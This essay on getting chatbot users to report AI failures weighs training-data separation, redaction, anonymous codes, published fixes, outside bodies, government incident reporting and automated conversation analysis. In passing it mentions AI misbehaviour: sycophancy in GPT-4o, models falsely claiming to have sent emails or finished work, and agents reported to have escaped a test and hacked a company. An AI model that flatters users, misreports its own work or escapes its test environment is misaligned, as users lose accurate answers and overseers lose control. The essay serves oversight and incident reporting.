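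**Health.** Someone who discusses an addiction or a psychiatric diagnosis may fear that an employer or insurer will find out. Some people also face legal risk. In 2022, Nebraska police used a warrant to obtain Facebook messages between a mother and daughter in a case about an illegal abortion. A woman who gets a dangerous answer from a chatbot about abortion pills has good reason to want it fixed, but she may avoid reporting it because the report would create a longer-lasting record of her question.

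**Crime and immigration.** OpenAI said in August 2025 that it may refer conversations to the police if its reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. That covers far less than every confession, but users may not know what it covers. An undocumented immigrant who gets false advice about a visa is in much the same position as a crime victim who is afraid to call the police. So is someone who asks how to correct a fraudulent tax return, because complaining about the answer would mean admitting the fraud.

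Samsung restricted its staff's use of AI chatbots in 2023 after engineers uploaded internal source code to ChatGPT. If an engineer breaks such a rule and the chatbot's code then deletes a database, the engineer can't easily report the failure without revealing the violation. This user most resembles a pilot, who often has to admit a mistake to report a hazard. The pilot can have penalties waived, but a safe harbor offered by an AI developer would only stop the developer from punishing the engineer, and the employer still could.

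## What developers could do to keep users reporting

Developers could separate reports from training data, let users choose what to send, accept anonymous reports, tell people what their reports achieved, or route reports through an outside body. Nobody seems to have measured how any of these steps affects the reporting rate for AI misbehavior, so the evidence comes mostly from small studies and other fields.

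### Separating reports from training data

A ChatGPT user can't click thumbs-down to warn OpenAI without also letting it train on the conversation. OpenAI could instead offer a "Report a problem" option that lets staff read the conversation and investigate, with a separate box, unticked by default, for allowing training. If the user left the box unticked, OpenAI would delete the conversation after a short period. Anthropic already does something similar with transcripts that Claude Code users share after rating a session.

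In the decision rule, not training on a reported chat lowers *D*, the loss the user perceives in handing over the data. A user with a *D* of 3 stays silent if the tipping point is 2. If half of that loss comes from training and half from staff reading the chat, ruling out training lowers *D* to 1.5 and the user reports. A user with the same *D* who only minds staff reading the chat still won't report.

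There is only weak evidence that limiting how developers use reports would keep users reporting. NASA's strict limits on the use of pilots' reports helped its system succeed, but they protected pilots from punishment rather than preventing a company from profiting from the reports. In the vignette study of chatbot research, people were no less willing to take part when their data would be used for training.

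A separate option could still help. Frik and colleagues recommend a "Report a problem" path because some people with a serious problem don't think to use the thumbs. They suggest putting it in a menu, but in Ofcom's trial only 2% of people used a reporting option hidden in a menu. It would probably work better beside the answer, with a written label, since a flag icon next to the thumbs confused some of the eBay users.

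The main objection is that fixing a fault may require training on the report, but some faults can be fixed without it. OpenAI dealt with GPT-4o's sycophancy by changing the system prompt and restoring the previous version. A fault such as promising background work may need more training, but staff can write new examples of it with invented details and train on those. If they need the original, they can ask the user for permission to train on a couple of specific messages to fix that fault, which is a much narrower request than asking everyone in advance for permission to train on whole conversations.

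This won't satisfy users who object to the company benefiting at all from their report, but it should satisfy those who mainly don't want their own words in a training set.

A short storage period can also hold up an investigation. In the earlier example of a failure in health chats, the developer received one report every five days and acted once it had ten reports. If it deleted each report after 30 days, it would never hold more than about six, too few to trigger action. It could avoid this by keeping a short description of each fault, without personal details, after deleting the conversation.

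The developer would lose some training data. But thumbs data helped cause the sycophancy problem, so that loss may be smaller than it looks.

### Letting users choose what to send

A feedback form could show the conversation with only the faulty answer and the user's last message selected. The user could then add messages or black out names before sending. This would help people who fear exposure and programmers whose chats contain their employer's code.

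Many users won't put much work into a report. Most of the eBay users whom Frik and colleagues interviewed saw some use in attaching a screenshot, or at least didn't object, but many said they probably wouldn't bother. All of them wanted the software to capture it automatically. The researchers also tested a link that let people withdraw their feedback for six seconds after sending it. Many didn't notice the link, but several thought it would be useful after writing something "in the heat of the moment".

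An excerpt can leave out information the developer needs. The Claude Code bug that made the model forgetful appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and a copy of one forgetful answer wouldn't show the pause. Some of the missing information isn't private. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers want to know the model, its version, the user's location and whether the user was on a website, an app or another company's product. Software can attach most of this without including anything the user wrote.

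A more ambitious approach is to replace the user's data with different data that causes the same fault. Castro, Costa and Martin, in *Better Bug Reporting With Better Privacy* (2008), did this for ordinary software at Microsoft. At the time, Microsoft's privacy policy told people who worried that a crash report contained personal information not to send it. The researchers suspected that many users couldn't tell what a report contained and sent nothing to be safe. Their method has four steps:

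1. After a crash, software on the user's computer replays the failed run and records each instruction.
2. It treats every character of the input as an unknown and notes each point where the program's next step depended on one. If the program checked that the first letter was "G", the condition is that the first letter must be "G".
3. A constraint solver, a program that finds values to fit a set of conditions, produces a different input that leads to the same crash.
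4. The user sees how much the new input reveals about the original and decides whether to send it.

In one example, a web server had room for a 20-character address and crashed on a longer one. The address that crashed it contained a customer's name, an embarrassing product and a credit card number, all of which appeared in the standard Windows crash report. To cause the same crash, a request only had to begin with "GET" and a space, followed by 21 characters that were not spaces or line breaks, so the new input contained "GET", a space and filler.

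The researchers measured the privacy loss in bits. If a fraction $\alpha$ of all possible inputs of the same length meet the conditions, the report reveals at most $-\log_2 \alpha$ bits about the original. In the web server example, each of the first four characters was fixed, which reveals 8 bits per character. Each of the other 21 could take 254 of 256 possible values, which reveals about 0.011 bits per character. The total is 32.2 bits, almost all from the word "GET" and the space.

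Castro and colleagues tested the method on real crashes in five programs. One crash involved a confidential product specification that Microsoft Word couldn't open. Word's recovery tool extracted 28,295 words from the original file but only three formatting terms from the substitute file. The substitute revealed about 0.2% of the original's bits. Every report was ready in less than 100 seconds. The researchers didn't test whether people would send more reports.

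The method would be much harder to apply to a language model. Word's crash depended on a small part of the document, so the solver could change almost everything else. In a language model, every word of the conversation can affect every word of the answer, through billions of calculations with decimal numbers. The 2008 prototype couldn't handle conditions that involved such calculations, so it kept the original characters wherever one occurred. It might therefore return a chatbot user's conversation unchanged.

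Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so rerunning the original conversation may not reproduce the fault. Some faults are harder for a computer to detect than a crash, since recognising bad medical advice, for example, often takes a doctor.

A developer could instead have an AI rewrite the conversation with invented details, run the new version several times and check whether the fault returns. If the fault appears in 20% of answers, ten runs have an 89% chance of showing it at least once. The user could compare the two versions and send only the invented one. The developer would need more computing power, and the method would fail if the fault depended on a detail the AI had changed, such as a rare combination of medicines.

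### Accepting anonymous reports

A developer could accept reports from people who haven't signed in and give each reporter a random code. Staff would post questions under the code, and the reporter could return to answer them or see whether the developer had fixed the fault.

Few organisations let people report AI flaws anonymously. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that only three allowed it: Anthropic's program on HackerOne, the CERT Coordination Center for software security, and the AI Incident Database.

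In the study of willingness to join chatbot research, whether people could be identified mattered more than any other data term. Most of the eBay users were less concerned, and a few thought the switch for withholding their user ID was for requesting a reply. A code would suit both groups because it would let developers follow up without knowing the user's name. This would probably matter most in conversations about health, crime or immigration, where being identified could do real harm.

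California already requires something similar for employees. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to let staff who work on serious safety risks report dangers anonymously, and to update each person who reports every month on the investigation. A company with hundreds of millions of users couldn't write to every reporter each month, but it could show the status of a fault to anyone who enters a code.

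A developer cannot easily make reports truly anonymous when it already has the conversations. If a user attaches a passage, the company can search its servers for the same words and find the account. The user then has to trust the company's promise not to search, and a court could still order it to. Users who describe the fault in their own words are safer, but they give the developer less evidence.

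Allowing anonymous reports would also attract more false ones, since the developer can't ban the sender or check their record. The developer could limit the damage by acting on a report only after staff reproduce the fault or several similar reports arrive. NASA avoids some of these problems by removing pilots' names only after it has checked their reports, but this works only if reporters trust the recipient with their names.

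### Telling people what their reports achieved

If users feel that reporting is pointless, a developer could confirm that it has received each report, tell the user when it fixes the fault, and regularly publish a list of reported problems and fixes. For example, an entry might list how many people reported that the model falsely claimed to have sent emails, and when the company fixed this.

Publishing a list of fixes raises *p* in the decision rule, the user's estimate of the chance of a fix. The user who put *p* at 0.04 did not report even when *D* was only 1. If published fixes raise that user's *p* to 0.1, the left side rises from 1.8 to 3 and they report. Since a single report rarely decides whether a fault is fixed, the list may work mainly by making people feel that reporting is worthwhile.

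There is fairly good evidence from other fields that responding to reports helps keep people reporting. Bug hunters complained most about slow or missing responses, users of AI companions described being met with silence and blame, and NASA sent pilots a safety bulletin with the receipt for their report. But more frequent acknowledgments alone hardly changed how many UK children reported in 2025, so acknowledging a report probably does little without further follow-up.

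The wording of the receipt may matter too. Several eBay users took a short thank-you message as a sign that the company would take their feedback seriously. One suggested that the company say so outright and explain whether anyone would contact them. Frik and colleagues advise companies to admit that they probably won't reply individually. Participants also trusted a form more when it let them both pick a category and write details, because they thought the category would send the report to the right team.

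A developer can publish fixes only if the reports are good enough to act on. In *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 45 people spent three weeks looking for harmful bias in the image generator Stable Diffusion, using tools for comparing pictures, seeing what others had found and writing structured reports. Ten people who worked on generative AI in industry then reviewed the reports and found them useful enough to act on, though the study didn't track whether anyone fixed the problems.

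In an earlier part of the project, people noticed more when they drew on their own experience, such as places they had lived or jobs they knew. Some of the most useful reports may therefore contain personal details that a cautious user would remove.

Publishing fixes takes staff time and may embarrass the company. Describing a flaw before fixing it can also help attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of the GPT-4o and Claude Code problems, but only after widespread complaints. A user who reports a less publicized fault has no comparable way to find out what happened.

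### Sending reports through an outside body

A user who distrusts a developer may still report to someone else. FLARE-AI, the system that Longpre and colleagues built, aims to make this easier by sending one report to several recipients.

The 12 reporting systems the team surveyed differed widely. OpenAI's security bounty form had 7 fields, while a form run by MITRE, a US research organisation, had 53. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had ways to report flaws. The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. People who file reports wanted a simple form, while those who receive them wanted detail.

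FLARE-AI tries to satisfy both groups by starting with three yes-or-no questions. The reporter states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which other questions appear. Only six of up to 30 fields are required. If the case involves child sexual abuse material, the system directs the reporter to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report, because possessing the evidence may be illegal.

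The reporter can download the finished report without giving a name, and the system doesn't store a copy. They can then send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. Several organisations have committed to accepting reports sent this way. Someone who distrusts OpenAI could send a report only to the AI Incident Database, though OpenAI might then never see it.

Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had found, but there are no figures yet on whether it increases reporting. The consultation covered experts, not ordinary chatbot users, and even a short form takes longer to fill in than clicking thumbs-down. Once a report reaches a developer, the reporter also depends on what the developer does with it.

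Dai and colleagues propose a different system, called aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular AI system report their experiences, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns trigger action. The administrator can be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outside body. In one hypothetical example, a nonprofit collects complaints from a bank's loan applicants. Many refusals of financially healthy Black applicants could support a discrimination case, even though a single refusal proves little.

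This differs from a bug bounty, where staff usually deal with each flaw separately, and from the AI Incident Database, which isn't limited to one system. Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. To show what one could find, they cite an analysis of the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, and researchers could have spotted the trend almost as it happened.

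Combining reports could also reduce how much private information each person has to give. If 300 people report that a chatbot gave them the wrong dose of a common medicine, the administrator may need only the model's version, the medicine, the dose the chatbot gave and the correct dose from each person. The administrator can then ask a few volunteers for full conversations.

However, an administrator sees only what people choose to report, and an outside body doesn't know how many people used the system without trouble. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong answers to 1,000 people asking about recipes and 1,000 asking about medicines. If 2% of the first group report the error, but only 0.4% of the second do because of privacy fears, the administrator gets 20 complaints about recipes and four about medicines, and might wrongly conclude that recipes are the bigger problem. Organised groups could also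 distort the results with false reports, as the "Operation Smackdown" bloggers tried to do on YouTube.

### Reporting to governments

California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of "critical safety incidents" from both AI developers and the public. People can submit them confidentially through an online portal, according to the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

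The law defines these incidents narrowly. They include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Lying to a user about finishing a task doesn't count. Even when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, the state said the incident fell below the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

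The law gives reporters some privacy. They must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, but they don't have to provide a transcript. The reports are also exempt from public-records requests. However, officials may pass them to the federal government. Officials must first consider trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but they aren't required to consider the reporter's privacy, which may not reassure an undocumented immigrant.

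Reporting to the state may also seem futile, because the office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. From 2027 it must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with identifying details removed, so someone who files a report could wait a long time to learn anything.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) reports that the state recommended expanding incident reporting in November 2026. The expansion is not yet law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and urges California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

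The EU's AI Act puts the main duty to report serious incidents on companies. Its definition of a serious incident is broader than California's and includes serious harm to one person's health. But much of the Act applies only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. The EU has delayed the main rules for these until December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products as safety components, according to the European Parliament.

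The delay covers the sections that define high-risk systems and set most of their requirements, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The duty to report incidents involving these systems is in a different chapter, but it may have little practical effect until the definition applies. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Office now also supervises products, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and will receive incident reports about them.

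Developers still need user reports under these laws. In California, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. But if a developer's own monitoring misses an incident and nobody reports it to the developer, California's deadline never starts. A company that makes reporting unpleasant may therefore have fewer incidents to disclose.

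### Analysing conversations instead

Developers can also look for problems in conversations that nobody has reported. According to Dai and colleagues, Anthropic's Clio sorts a batch of Claude conversations into groups of similar ones and then has Claude label each group. It can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for, without relying on users' willingness to report them.

Clio uses many more people's data than a user report does. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, an automated system would have to process about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of including one case. A user who notices the same failure can report it by sharing one conversation. Most people whose conversations the system processes have nothing to report, and they may not know that their conversations were processed.

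Alex Tamkin and colleagues, who introduced Clio in 2024, tried to limit the intrusion by having Claude leave private details out of its summaries and by discarding groups that contained too few people. These measures protect individuals, but discarding small groups also makes Clio poorly suited to finding rare failures. Clio was also designed to show how people use Claude, so a group labelled "questions about medication" doesn't show which answers were wrong. A user who reports a wrong dose has already identified the fault.

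Automated analysis could make users feel more exploited. In the survey of ChatGPT users, people objected more to data collection they hadn't been told about. If users learn that a company studies all their chats because too few people file reports, some may trust it less and report even less, which would make the company depend more on the analysis. Companies should therefore use automated analysis alongside reports and explain clearly what they do with the data.

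### Which measures to try first

This ranking favors measures that cost little and have some evidence behind them.

| Rank | Measure | Evidence that it would increase reporting | Main cost | Useful even if data fears have little effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acknowledge reports and publish fixes | Moderate, mostly from other fields | Staff time | Yes, it counters futility |
| 2 | Separate reports from training | Weak | Some training data | Yes, if the new option is easy to see |
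| 3 | Accept anonymous reports with a follow-up code | Weak to moderate, mostly from hypothetical choices | More false reports | Slightly, because it makes follow-up easier |
| 4 | Let users choose and redact | Weak | Missing context; extra computing for rewritten chats | Slightly, for people with confidential work |
| 5 | Use an outside body | Moderate, from aviation | Low to accept its reports, high to run it | Yes, one report can reach several developers |

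Publishing fixes comes first because researchers have found a sense that reporting is futile in almost every field where they have looked for it, and because it would also help users who don't care about their data. The outside body comes last only because running one well is expensive. Developers can accept reports from FLARE-AI without waiting for an AI equivalent of NASA's system.

Separating reports from training ranks second despite the weak evidence, because it is cheap and gives people with serious problems an obvious place to report them. Making the reporting option more visible may increase reports more than easing privacy concerns does. If fears about training reduce a developer's reports by 18%, as in the earlier estimate, removing those fears completely would increase reports by about 22%. In Ofcom's trial, moving the reporting option out of a menu tripled the share of people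 who used it.

A developer could start by putting a "Report a problem" option beside each answer, leaving training off unless the user ticks a box, and publishing a monthly list of what it fixed. It could show half of its users a version with training on by default to measure how many fewer reports they submit.
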